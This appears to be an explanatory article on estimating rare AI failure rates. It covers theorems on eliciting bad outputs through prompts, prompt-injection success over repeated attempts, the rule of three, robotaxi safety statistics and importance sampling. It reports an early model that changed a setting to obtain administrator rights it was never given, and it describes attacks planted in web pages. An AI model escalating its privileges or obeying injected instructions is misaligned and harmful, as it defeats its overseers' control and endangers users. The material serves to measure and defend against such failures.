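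In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public models for tokens that can never rank first. For each token, a fast program looked for an input to the model's last step that would rank it first. Where the program failed, a slower method either found such an input or proved that none existed. None of the seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, had tokens that could never rank first, but 13 of the 143 translation models did. Most of these tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were word stems. The models tested are now mainly of historical interest. The search covered only the last step, so a token that passed might still need an input that no text produces.

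If an operator stops every answer at 1,000 tokens, longer answers have probability zero. But the limit applies to each answer separately, and a user can usually ask the model to continue.

### Reaching any output from some input

So far the prompt has been fixed. Someone who can choose the input wants to know whether any input leads to a particular output. A function is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) works out which network designs have this property. Because nobody can predict the exact weights that training will produce, it looks for designs that are "almost always" surjective, meaning surjective for all weights except a set of zero volume, such as the case where every weight is zero.

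Their main result concerns how layers work in most modern language models. Each layer adds a correction to its input, but it calculates that correction from a copy of the input rescaled to a standard size, so the correction stays below a fixed limit however large the input is. Suppose a layer works on a single number and its correction is never more than 5 in either direction. An input of 94 then gives an output of at most 99, and an input of 106 gives at least 101. The output changes without jumps as the input rises, so some input in between gives exactly 100.

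For long lists of numbers, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces this last step. It states that any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. To reach a target y, the input x must equal y minus the correction at x. Because the correction is limited in size, the map that sends x to y minus the correction at x takes a large enough ball into itself, so a suitable x exists. A stack of surjective layers is also surjective, so this result covers the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

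| Design | Can some input reach every output? |
|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | Not in general |
| Standard attention (the part that combines information from different tokens) on its own | Not in general |
| Retention, a simplified form of attention | Almost always |
| Any continuous layer that rescales its input first and adds a correction to the original | Always |
| A layer that rescales its output instead | No, because every output has the standard size |
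| A transformer that feeds each output back in as its next input | No, from the second output onwards |

The last row matters most for language models, which generate text by feeding their own output back in. A transformer moves the list of numbers at each position by at most a fixed distance. If its first output becomes its next input, its second output cannot be further than that from the first.

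The inputs in these proofs are arbitrary lists of numbers, not text. A language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, but the theorem also covers the infinitely many lists that match no token. A length limit leaves only finitely many prompts, which cannot cover a continuous range of outputs. Jiang and Haghtalab write that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks with typed prompts. The theorems do apply to someone who has a copy of the model and can feed numbers straight into it. Using GPT-2, Jiang and Haghtalab found inputs that made the last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, published years after the model was trained. Making a model produce a sentence therefore does not show that the model memorised it.

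Robots come closer to the theorem's setting, because their sensors supply numbers. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that, for one common design of robot controller, almost any series of actions has some series of observations that leads to it. But their proof allows observations of any size, and a real camera's readings have a limited range.

The theorem guarantees that an input exists but gives no practical way to find it. The searcher must also already know the desired output, so the search cannot reveal a secret. A program that copies its input to its output is also surjective, so surjectivity alone does not make a system dangerous. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that attackers need to succeed only sometimes, and that people keep getting round safety training in practice. They conclude that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence. The record of successful attacks supports that conclusion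 better than the theorem does.

### Behaviours that a model keeps with a small probability

A theorem from 2023 does concern text. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. The ill-behaved component has a weight α, which safety training makes small. They proved that if α is above zero and certain assumptions hold, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the ill-behaved component. The number of sentences that is enough is

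(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and β measures how strongly each sentence of the prompt points to the ill-behaved component. Behaviour scores range from -1 to +1, and ε is how close the model's average score must come to the level that defines the ill-behaved component.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, under which a prompt shifts weight towards whichever component was more likely to produce it. If each sentence is e^β times as likely under the ill-behaved component, n sentences multiply the odds in its favour by e^(βn). That component has most of the weight once βn exceeds ln(1/α), where α is its initial weight, so the required prompt length grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. The table uses β = 5 and ε = 0.1.

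| Weight of the ill-behaved component | Sentences that are enough |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2.1 |
| One in a million | 3.5 |
| One in a billion | 4.9 |
| One in a trillion | 6.3 |

Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences to the prompt needed to elicit it. Generating 1,000 answers to each prompt and showing only the best-behaved one also adds about 1.4. Safety training could even shorten the prompt if it makes the two components easier to tell apart. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times as large for a safety-trained Llama 2 model as for the version without that training. If training cut α from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raised β from 4 to 20, the number of sentences needed would fall from 2.6 to 1.2. They conjecture, but do not prove, that training has this effect in general.

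Their experiments fit the theory, but with one large substitution. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, so they used a copy of the model trained to behave badly. They gave the safety-trained model increasingly long prompts typical of the copy, and its output came to resemble the copy's at about the predicted length of three sentences.

The assumptions are stronger than the paper's summary suggests. The summary claims that for any behaviour with a probability above zero, some prompt can trigger it. Softmax gives every behaviour such a probability, so this would mean that someone could draw any behaviour out of any language model. But the proof requires a component of the model that stays ill-behaved after every prompt, and text that separates this component from the rest. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a harmful sentence each time, whatever came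 before, no prompt can raise that chance, and the theorem does not cover the model. The theorem covers lasting tendencies that a prompt can bring out, and Wolf and colleagues assume, with some evidence, that real models contain them.

### Writing something and doing it

All these results concern what a model can write. An agent acts only when the software around it turns its text into a tool call. Softmax gives a perfect payment instruction a positive probability, but if the agent's software has no tool for sending payments, the probability of a payment is zero.

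This holds only if no other route leads to the same result. A general tool such as a command line can do thousands of things that nobody listed, and a person or another program may act on what the agent writes. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, describes an early version that changed a setting so that a test program would run its command with administrator rights. Nobody had given it those rights, but the environment left a way to get them. This is one reason engineers restrict an agent's permissions in the environment itself instead of relying on the list of tools.

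Using software to check each tool call offers weaker protection than removing the tool, because a harmful call becomes less likely but remains possible. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of the model, in extended-thinking mode, on 129 web-browsing tasks with attacks planted in the pages. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 tasks. With safeguards that flagged suspicious content and blocked dangerous calls, they succeeded in none. That is strong evidence that those attacks rarely succeed against the safeguards, but a new attack could still get through.

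### Why a deliberate search changes the figure that matters

An overall failure probability weights each prompt by its share of the traffic. Someone trying to cause a failure chooses the prompt, so those weights don't apply.

The first section described two models that both fail once in a million uses. One has the same tiny chance of failing on every prompt, and the other always fails on one prompt in a million. Choosing prompts carefully doesn't help someone who is trying to make the first model fail. With the second, they need to find only one bad prompt, and then the model fails every time they use it. They would have a 0.1% chance of finding one in 1,000 random guesses, but people who search on purpose learn from each reply and from one another instead of guessing at random.

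For a deliberate searcher, the right figure is therefore the worst case, meaning the highest elicitation probability among the prompts that the searcher could find. Testers can establish only a lower bound, since the worst case is at least as bad as the best attack they have found. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made this point about 6,000 failed attempts to trick a model. He thought they didn't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would fail, and he still advised against using such models where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

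### How success grows with the number of attempts

Attackers have limited time, so a practical measure is how often they succeed within a given number of attempts. This measure lies between the average and the absolute worst case. Most published figures concern prompt injection, in which someone hides a malicious instruction in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The security firm Gray Swan ran a benchmark of 19 scenarios and reported success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 - (1 - p)^k.

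The latest figures from that benchmark are too low to test the formula well. In Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time. The formula predicts 9.5%, but the 0.1% is rounded. The unrounded rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, for which the formula gives 4.9% to 13.9%. Claude Opus 4.8, also at 0.1% for one attempt, reached 9.6% with 100 attempts.

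Higher success rates give a clearer test. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a report on the technology news site The Decoder, gives all three figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in 2025. The table compares them with results from 2026 system cards, all for models in extended-thinking mode. Anthropic included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison on a newer benchmark.

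| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | 57.5% | 99.99995% |

The Opus 4.5 figures need some caution because Gray Swan and Anthropic later corrected grading errors in the benchmark. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists Opus 4.5 at 16.5% after 100 attempts, without extended thinking. The coding result is stronger evidence. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. If every attempt had a 7.03% chance of success, the chance of all 200 failing in a given scenario would be about one in two million, but all 200 failed in 17 of the 40.

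The attempts are not independent because they share a target, and some targets are much weaker than others. In the coding test, all the successes came from 23 scenarios, where about 12% of attempts worked. A similar split reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, the success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100. Other mixtures would also fit these three numbers, and a scenario where 100 attempts have failed may still give a success on the next.

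Variation between targets always lowers the result relative to the formula, because repeated attempts on a resistant target mostly fail. Learning raises it, because an attacker who improves with each reply does better on later attempts. In these tests, variation between targets had the larger effect.

Single-attempt success rates can also be a misleading way to compare models. In the coding test, 2.34% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, a third of the rate for Opus 4.8. But after 200 attempts, the attacker had broken 24 of 40 scenarios with Opus 4.7 and 23 with Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 is therefore the better choice if the only concern is meeting an attack by chance, but these results give no reason to prefer either model against a persistent attacker.

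Results from one task don't carry over to another either. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding scenarios, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of the scenarios. The two tests used different attackers, so the gap does not come from the task alone.

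Anthropic notes that attackers outside the laboratory, unlike those in these tests, don't know exactly how the target works and are more likely to be detected if they make repeated attempts. But they can attack many targets at once. The independence formula does apply to one attempt against each of many unrelated targets, because each target is drawn independently from a mix of weak and strong ones. At a 4.7% success rate, 100 such targets give a 99.2% chance of at least one success. Prompt injection suits this approach because, as Anthropic points out, a single malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it.

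## What does a test with no failures show?

After Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 5, none of the attacks planted in 129 web-browsing tasks succeeded. A result like this puts an upper bound on the probability of failure. The bound depends mainly on the number of trials and is often higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

The chance of no failure in n independent trials, (1 - p)^n, shrinks as the failure probability p rises, so a clean test is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out every value that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper limit, which solves

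(1 - p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly -3. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is very close to -p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who may read of a complication rate of zero or may not yet have had a disaster with a procedure. The paper gives the rule for more than 30 trials. At 30, the rule's upper limit is 10% and the exact limit is 9.5%. For attacks like those in the 129 web-browsing tasks, the upper limit is about 2.3%.

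A 95% limit means that if p were above the limit, a clean test would have had less than one chance in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that p lies below the limit. When people test many candidates, at least one is likely to pass by luck. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of an agent, each of which fails once in 1,000 runs on average, and runs each one 3,000 times. There is a 64% chance that at least one version passes without a failure, and the developer can then release that version and truthfully report a clean test.

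### The exact limit and a worked example

The Clopper–Pearson limit, published in 1934, works for any number of failures and trials. It is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no more failures than the test produced falls to 5%. With no failures, this is 1 - 0.05^(1/n). For 3,000 clean runs it gives 0.000998, practically the same as the rule of three. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit to about 1 in 630, and two raise it to about 1 in 480.

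Some statistical software gives a higher figure for a test with no failures. R-bloggers' *Example 10.8*, for instance, puts the 95% limit at 3.69/n. The difference is a matter of convention, since a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and -ln 0.025 is 3.69. For 3,000 runs without a failure, the two-sided limit is about 1 in 810.

An operator who has seen 3,000 clean runs can therefore say that the failure probability is probably no more than 1 in 1,000. If the service then handles a million uses a day, the test result is consistent with as many as 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million clean runs. Lowering it enough to give a 95% chance of a day with no failures would take about 58 million.

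### Adding what people already believe

Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of p before the test, and update it with the result. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, a test with no failures makes each value's weight proportional to (1 - p)^n. The chance that p exceeds some limit L is then (1 - L)^(n+1), so the 95% limit is almost identical to the one from the rule of three. Unlike that limit, this one does mean there is a 95% chance that p is lower, given the prior.

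Under the same prior, after n clean runs, the chance that the next m runs are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). An agent with 3,000 clean runs has about an even chance of completing another 3,000 without a failure, and a 0.3% chance of completing another million.

The limit depends on the prior. Every row of the table assumes 3,000 runs with no failures. The last two rows start with all failure rates equally likely, then add the record of an earlier version that the assessor considers equivalent.

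| Belief before the test | 95% limit after it |
|---|---|
| All values of p equally likely | 1 in 1,000 |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that favours values near 0 and 1 | 1 in 1,560 |
| Each factor of ten between one in a billion and 1 equally likely | 1 in 6,500 |
| Earlier version had no failures in 27,000 runs | 1 in 10,000 |
| Earlier version had 10 failures in 10,000 runs | 1 in 770 |

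The first three priors are all meant to express ignorance, yet their limits differ by a factor of more than six. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticizes "noninformative" priors for this and recommends putting real knowledge into the prior instead. It also warns that a deliberately cautious limit can have the opposite effect when used in a further calculation, and concludes that it is better to be candid than conservative.

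*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticizes the rule of three because its caution adds up when people combine several limits. Suppose a team tests for ten kinds of failure, with 3,000 clean runs for each. Adding the ten limits suggests a total failure probability of up to 1 in 100. But the chance that all 30,000 runs are clean depends only on the sum of the ten probabilities, and the 95% limit on that sum is still 1 in 1,000. The rule can also distort comparisons between agents. If agent A had no failures in 3,000 runs and agent B had two in the same number, quoting A's limit (1 in 1,000) next to B's observed rate (1 in 1,500) makes A's better record look worse.

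### When the grader misses failures

These limits assume that the grader, the person or program that marks each run, catches every failure. If it misses a random fifth of them, each run is marked as a failure with probability 0.8p. The test then limits 0.8p to 1 in 1,000, so the limit on p rises to 1 in 800, or 1,250 failures in a million daily uses.

Testers have to measure the grader's miss rate, usually by showing it known failures. If it catches 40 out of 50, its estimated catch rate is 80%, but the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 66% to 90%. With a catch rate of 66%, the upper limit on p would be about 1 in 660.

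Random misses are easier to handle than systematic ones. A grader that checks only an agent's final message will miss every case where the agent reports a booking it never made. Its detection rate for that kind of failure is zero, so no number of clean runs puts any limit on p. Testing the grader on a known failure of the same kind would reveal the problem, but only if the testers thought to include one.

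### When the same prompts repeat

Testers often run each prompt many times, because writing a good prompt takes longer than running one. A test of 30 prompts with 100 runs each has 3,000 runs, but it can support only a far weaker claim about the prompts that users will send than a test of 3,000 different prompts run once each.

Some prompts may fail every time and others never. Suppose the testers drew 30 prompts at random from real traffic and ran each one 100 times. Suppose also that a share q of traffic is vulnerable prompts, which fail with probability r on each run, and that the rest never fail. The overall failure probability is then qr. A vulnerable prompt passes all 100 runs with probability (1 - r)^100, so the whole test shows no failures with probability (1 - q(1 - (1 - r)^100))^30. For a given r, setting this probability to 5% and solving for q gives the largest share of vulnerable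 prompts that the test does not rule out at 95% confidence.

| Failure chance on a vulnerable prompt | Largest share of vulnerable prompts | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 1 in 11 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 1 in 105 |
| 1% | 15% | 1 in 670 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the worst case, the 3,000 runs give only as much information as 30 trials, and the operator could face 95,000 failures a day. Running 3,000 different prompts once each avoids this problem. Each run is then an independent draw from the traffic and fails with probability qr, so the limit is 1 in 1,000 whatever q and r are. Repeats are still useful for measuring how often one important prompt fails. This all assumes that the prompts resemble real traffic, which a later section discusses.

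### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Some safety-critical systems have to meet much harder targets. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini recalled that they had written their earlier work in response to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand.

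That earlier work, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), argued that ultrahigh dependability requirements often lie at or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle is more often showing that a system meets them than building one that does. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about life-critical software that year. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the record of failures that programmers have found and fixed, cannot avoid the need for excessive testing. Littlewood later wrote that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification.

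*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

A program might fail less than once in a billion hours, but no test of practical length could distinguish it from one that fails once in a million. Time is less of an obstacle for language models, because testers can run thousands of copies at once. At one cent per run, three billion runs would cost $30 million. But the testers would also need three billion realistic prompts and a grader that could spot a single failure among the answers.

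### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

Driverless cars have provided the best-known version of the argument. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, took the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and calculated how far test cars would have to drive to match it. If F is the chance of a failure in any one mile, the reliability R is 1 - F, and the number of clean miles needed for confidence C is

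n = ln(1 - C) / ln(R).

At 95% confidence, this gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the best case, because real cars will have some fatal crashes. Once there are failures, the relative uncertainty in the rate is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of their number. To measure the rate to within 20%, the testers would need 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. They would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the cars are 20% safer than people, if they really are. If the cars are only 5% safer, they would need 215 billion. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

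A contributor to a system-safety mailing list asked in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a good objection to the 400-year estimate for 100 cars, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants the evidence before allowing 100,000 cars on the road.

A short record with no failures shows very little. The Business Times' *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (2026) reports that self-driving passenger vehicles there covered 189,300 km with no accident that hurt anyone. Human drivers in Singapore have 0.37 such accidents per million km, so they would have had a 93% chance of covering the same distance without one. The rule of three gives the self-driving vehicles an upper limit of about 16 accidents per million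 km, which is 43 times the human rate. They would need to drive about eight million km without such an accident to bring that limit down to the human rate.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has the largest published record, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. In three of its five regions it had no crash that killed or seriously injured anyone, and its website lists all three as a 100% reduction. The rule of three gives each of these regions a different upper limit on its true crash rate, because Waymo drove a different number of miles in each.

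| Region | Miles driven (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are involved in fewer serious crashes than human drivers are. The Austin evidence is borderline, since its two-sided limit is about 0.175. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of a clean record over the same distance.

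Across all five regions, Waymo's percentages imply three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Given three crashes, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's serious-crash rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, about 183 instead of 1,024. An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering roughly 50 million miles, found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

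Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. The safer the cars are than human drivers, the fewer miles it takes to show it. If robotaxis halved the death rate, between one and two billion miles would probably be enough.

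The comparison also depends on who reports the crashes and which human drivers are the baseline. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that the institute's researchers read 736 federal crash reports on automated vehicles and judged that people would normally have reported only 22% of them. Other robotaxi companies do not have to publish comparable mileage, and without it nobody can calculate their crash rates. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap may mainly reflect automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that found 90% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That study addresses the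 objection about old cars but not the one about distracted drivers.

### Evidence other than clean runs

Test results can be combined with other evidence. An assessor can use an earlier version's record as a prior, as in the table above, if they can justify treating the versions as equivalent.

Few people can defend a complete prior, so a conservative Bayesian method requires an assessor to state only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability per run, p, is at most one in a million. The assessor then assumes the most pessimistic prior that fits this belief. For the chance that the next run fails after n runs without a failure, the worst case puts the remaining 10% of belief close to p = 1/n. A value that high substantially raises the estimated risk, but still had about a 37% chance of producing no failures in n runs. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the chance that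 the next run fails is then at most about 1 in 71,000, compared with 1 in 3,000 under a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely.

Most of that improvement comes from the initial 90% confidence. If the assessor starts with only 50%, the figure is about 1 in 10,700. The 3,000 clean runs also can't guarantee any increase in the 90%, because the remaining doubt might be concentrated on failure rates just above one in a million, which would almost never produce a failure in so short a test, so the assessor needs some other source for that confidence.

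One source of evidence is the system's design. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that engineers should build life-critical systems so that people can check them. Mathematical proof is feasible only if the system's structure suits it, and engineers can calculate reliability only if few components interact, in simple ways. An engineer cannot prove much about what a language model will write, but may be able to prove that a small program between the model and the bank refuses every payment above $100. If every payment goes through that program, the proof covers the large payments, and the test runs without failures only have to provide evidence about the remaining risks.

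Simulation can also provide evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and accelerated testing, along with pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. The next section explains related sampling methods that need fewer runs.

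### Why an update weakens the count

A test with no failures is evidence only about the system tested, and changing the model, prompt, tools or temperature makes it a different system. In the refund example, changing the temperature alone made the denial a hundred times as likely.

How much of the old record survives depends on how much worse the update could have made things. Suppose an engineer can justify the claim that it raised p by at most a factor of k. Each old run is then worth at least 1/k of a new one, and the limit is

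3 / (n_old/k + n_new).

If a system completes 3,000 runs without failure before an update and 300 after it, ignoring the update and pooling all the runs gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,100 on the failure rate p. If the update could have at most doubled p, the limit is 1 in 600, and if it could have raised p at most tenfold, the limit is 1 in 200. If no maximum increase can be justified, only the 300 new runs count, and the limit is 1 in 100.

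Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because, it says, dividing them by release would leave too few for useful statistics. The pooled results are therefore an average over many systems, weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether each new release is safe. The software has also changed since June. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), Waymo began updating the whole fleet in mid-September after a car lost sight of a police officer who had signalled it to stop, drove on and hit another vehicle.

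After fixing a failure, testers need new prompts to estimate an upper limit on the system's failure probability. If they rerun the same 3,000 prompts and see no failures, they have shown only that the fix works on those prompts. The developers have adjusted the system to pass them, so the prompts are no longer a random sample of what users will send. The count of failure-free prompts starts again from zero after each change, so a team that releases an update every week and tests each one on 3,000 new prompts can never show, from those tests alone, that its current system fails less than about once in 1,000 uses.

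## How can a failure too rare to appear in tests be measured?

A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure probability, about 3/n after n runs. To estimate the probability itself by counting, with a typical random error (standard error) of 10%, testers need to see about 100 failures. If the failure has a one-in-a-billion chance per run, that takes about 100 billion runs. Physicists, chemists and financial analysts long ago developed shortcuts for the same problem in their simulations, and since 2024 researchers have adapted those shortcuts to language models.

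### Random prompts and fixed prompts

A model's failure rate can mean the chance that a prompt drawn at random from some source makes the model fail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) started this line of research by studying that chance in models that always pick the most likely token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. Failure rate can also mean the elicitation probability of one fixed prompt, which is the chance that a response sampled for that prompt is a failure. An operator who wants the overall failure probability needs realistic prompts as well as a way to measure how likely each one is to cause a failure.

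Safety tests usually vary the prompts and sample only one or a few answers to each. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this misses. They sent 313 harmful requests, worded plainly and without tricks, to five open models trained to refuse them. They took each model's most likely answer to each request, sampled 10,000 more, and used another model to judge which were harmful.

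| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request.

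The judge may have flagged some harmless answers as harmful. If it did so for one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail at least once on 63% of the requests. The judge can't have been that unreliable on Olmo, because it flagged none of the 10,000 answers to 82% of the requests. It may have made more mistakes on the other models.

### Importance sampling

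Suppose a failure has a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring each time a model is sampled on a fixed prompt. A test of 500 ordinary samples has a 1 - 0.9999^500, or about 5%, chance of catching it at least once. About 95% of such tests therefore estimate the failure rate as zero. Nearly all the others find exactly one failure and estimate the rate as 1 in 500, which is 20 times too high.

Importance sampling draws the samples from a variant of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the variant does. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. After k samples from the variant, the estimate is

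(1/k) × [h(x1) × p(x1)/q(x1) + ... + h(xk) × p(xk)/q(xk)].

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of the answer. Testers calculate p(x) and q(x) by running both models over the same text and multiplying the probabilities that each model gives to the tokens.

The correction works because the variant gives a failing answer x with probability q(x), and each time it does, it adds p(x)/q(x) to the sum. On average, x contributes q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x) per sample. Adding this up over all failing answers gives the original model's failure probability. The estimate is therefore right on average as long as the variant can produce every failure the original can.

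Suppose the variant fails half the time, and each failing answer is exactly 5,000 times as likely as it was under the original. Every failure then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. A run of 500 samples contains about 250 failures, so the estimated failure rate of the original is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The number of failures typically varies by about 11, so the standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs for the same precision.

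Real variants make some failures much more likely than others, so their weights are uneven. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If the variant fails in a share r of its samples, the square of the relative standard error is

(1/k) × [(1 - r)/r + D/r],

where D is the variance of the weights among failures divided by the square of their average. In the example, r is 0.5 and D is zero. If the weights instead had a standard deviation three times their average, D would be 9, and the standard error would rise from 4.5% to about 19%.

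Uneven weights are hard to avoid with long answers, because an answer's weight is a product over all its tokens. If a variant makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 13,800 times as likely. The ideal variant would raise the probability of every failing answer by the same factor and never produce any other answer. A single sample from it would give the exact failure probability, but building it requires already knowing that probability.

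### When the variant misses a way of failing

Suppose an agent can lose a customer's data in two ways. It deletes a folder in 6 runs out of 100,000 and overwrites a file in 4 out of 100,000, so the true failure probability is again 1 in 10,000. The testers' variant deletes the folder in half of its runs but is no more likely than the original to overwrite the file.

In 500 samples, the variant deletes the folder about 250 times, each time with a weight of 0.00012. This gives an estimate of about 6 in 100,000, which is 40% too low. In about 98% of such tests, the variant never overwrites a file, and nothing in the results points to a problem. In the other 2%, one overwritten file with a weight of 1 raises the estimate to about 1 in 500. These jumps make the average over many tests correct, but a team that runs the test once will almost certainly report a figure that is too low.

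The effective sample size, the standard check on the weights, doesn't help. It falls when a few large weights dominate, but here all the observed weights are equal, so it takes its maximum value. Yang and colleagues warn that a finite sample can pass this check however much probability the unseen failures have.

If the variant could never overwrite a file, even the long-run average would be too low. Angell and colleagues prevent this by mixing some of the original model into the variant at each token, so that no failure becomes impossible. A failure that the variant rarely produces may still be unlikely to appear in 500 samples. Testers can reduce this problem by building several variants that aim at different kinds of failure, but this helps only with the kinds they have thought of.

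### Measurements on fixed prompts

For each of their five models, Angell and colleagues built a variant that refused harmful requests less often. They used a tenth of the requests to choose settings that kept the weights stable, then compared estimates from 1,000 variant samples per request with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. The estimates and counts agreed for most requests. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. This reduction is useful, but much smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the idealised example.

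They repeated the test with two of the models on harmless questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. Flattery was rarer, and importance sampling gave a larger advantage there.

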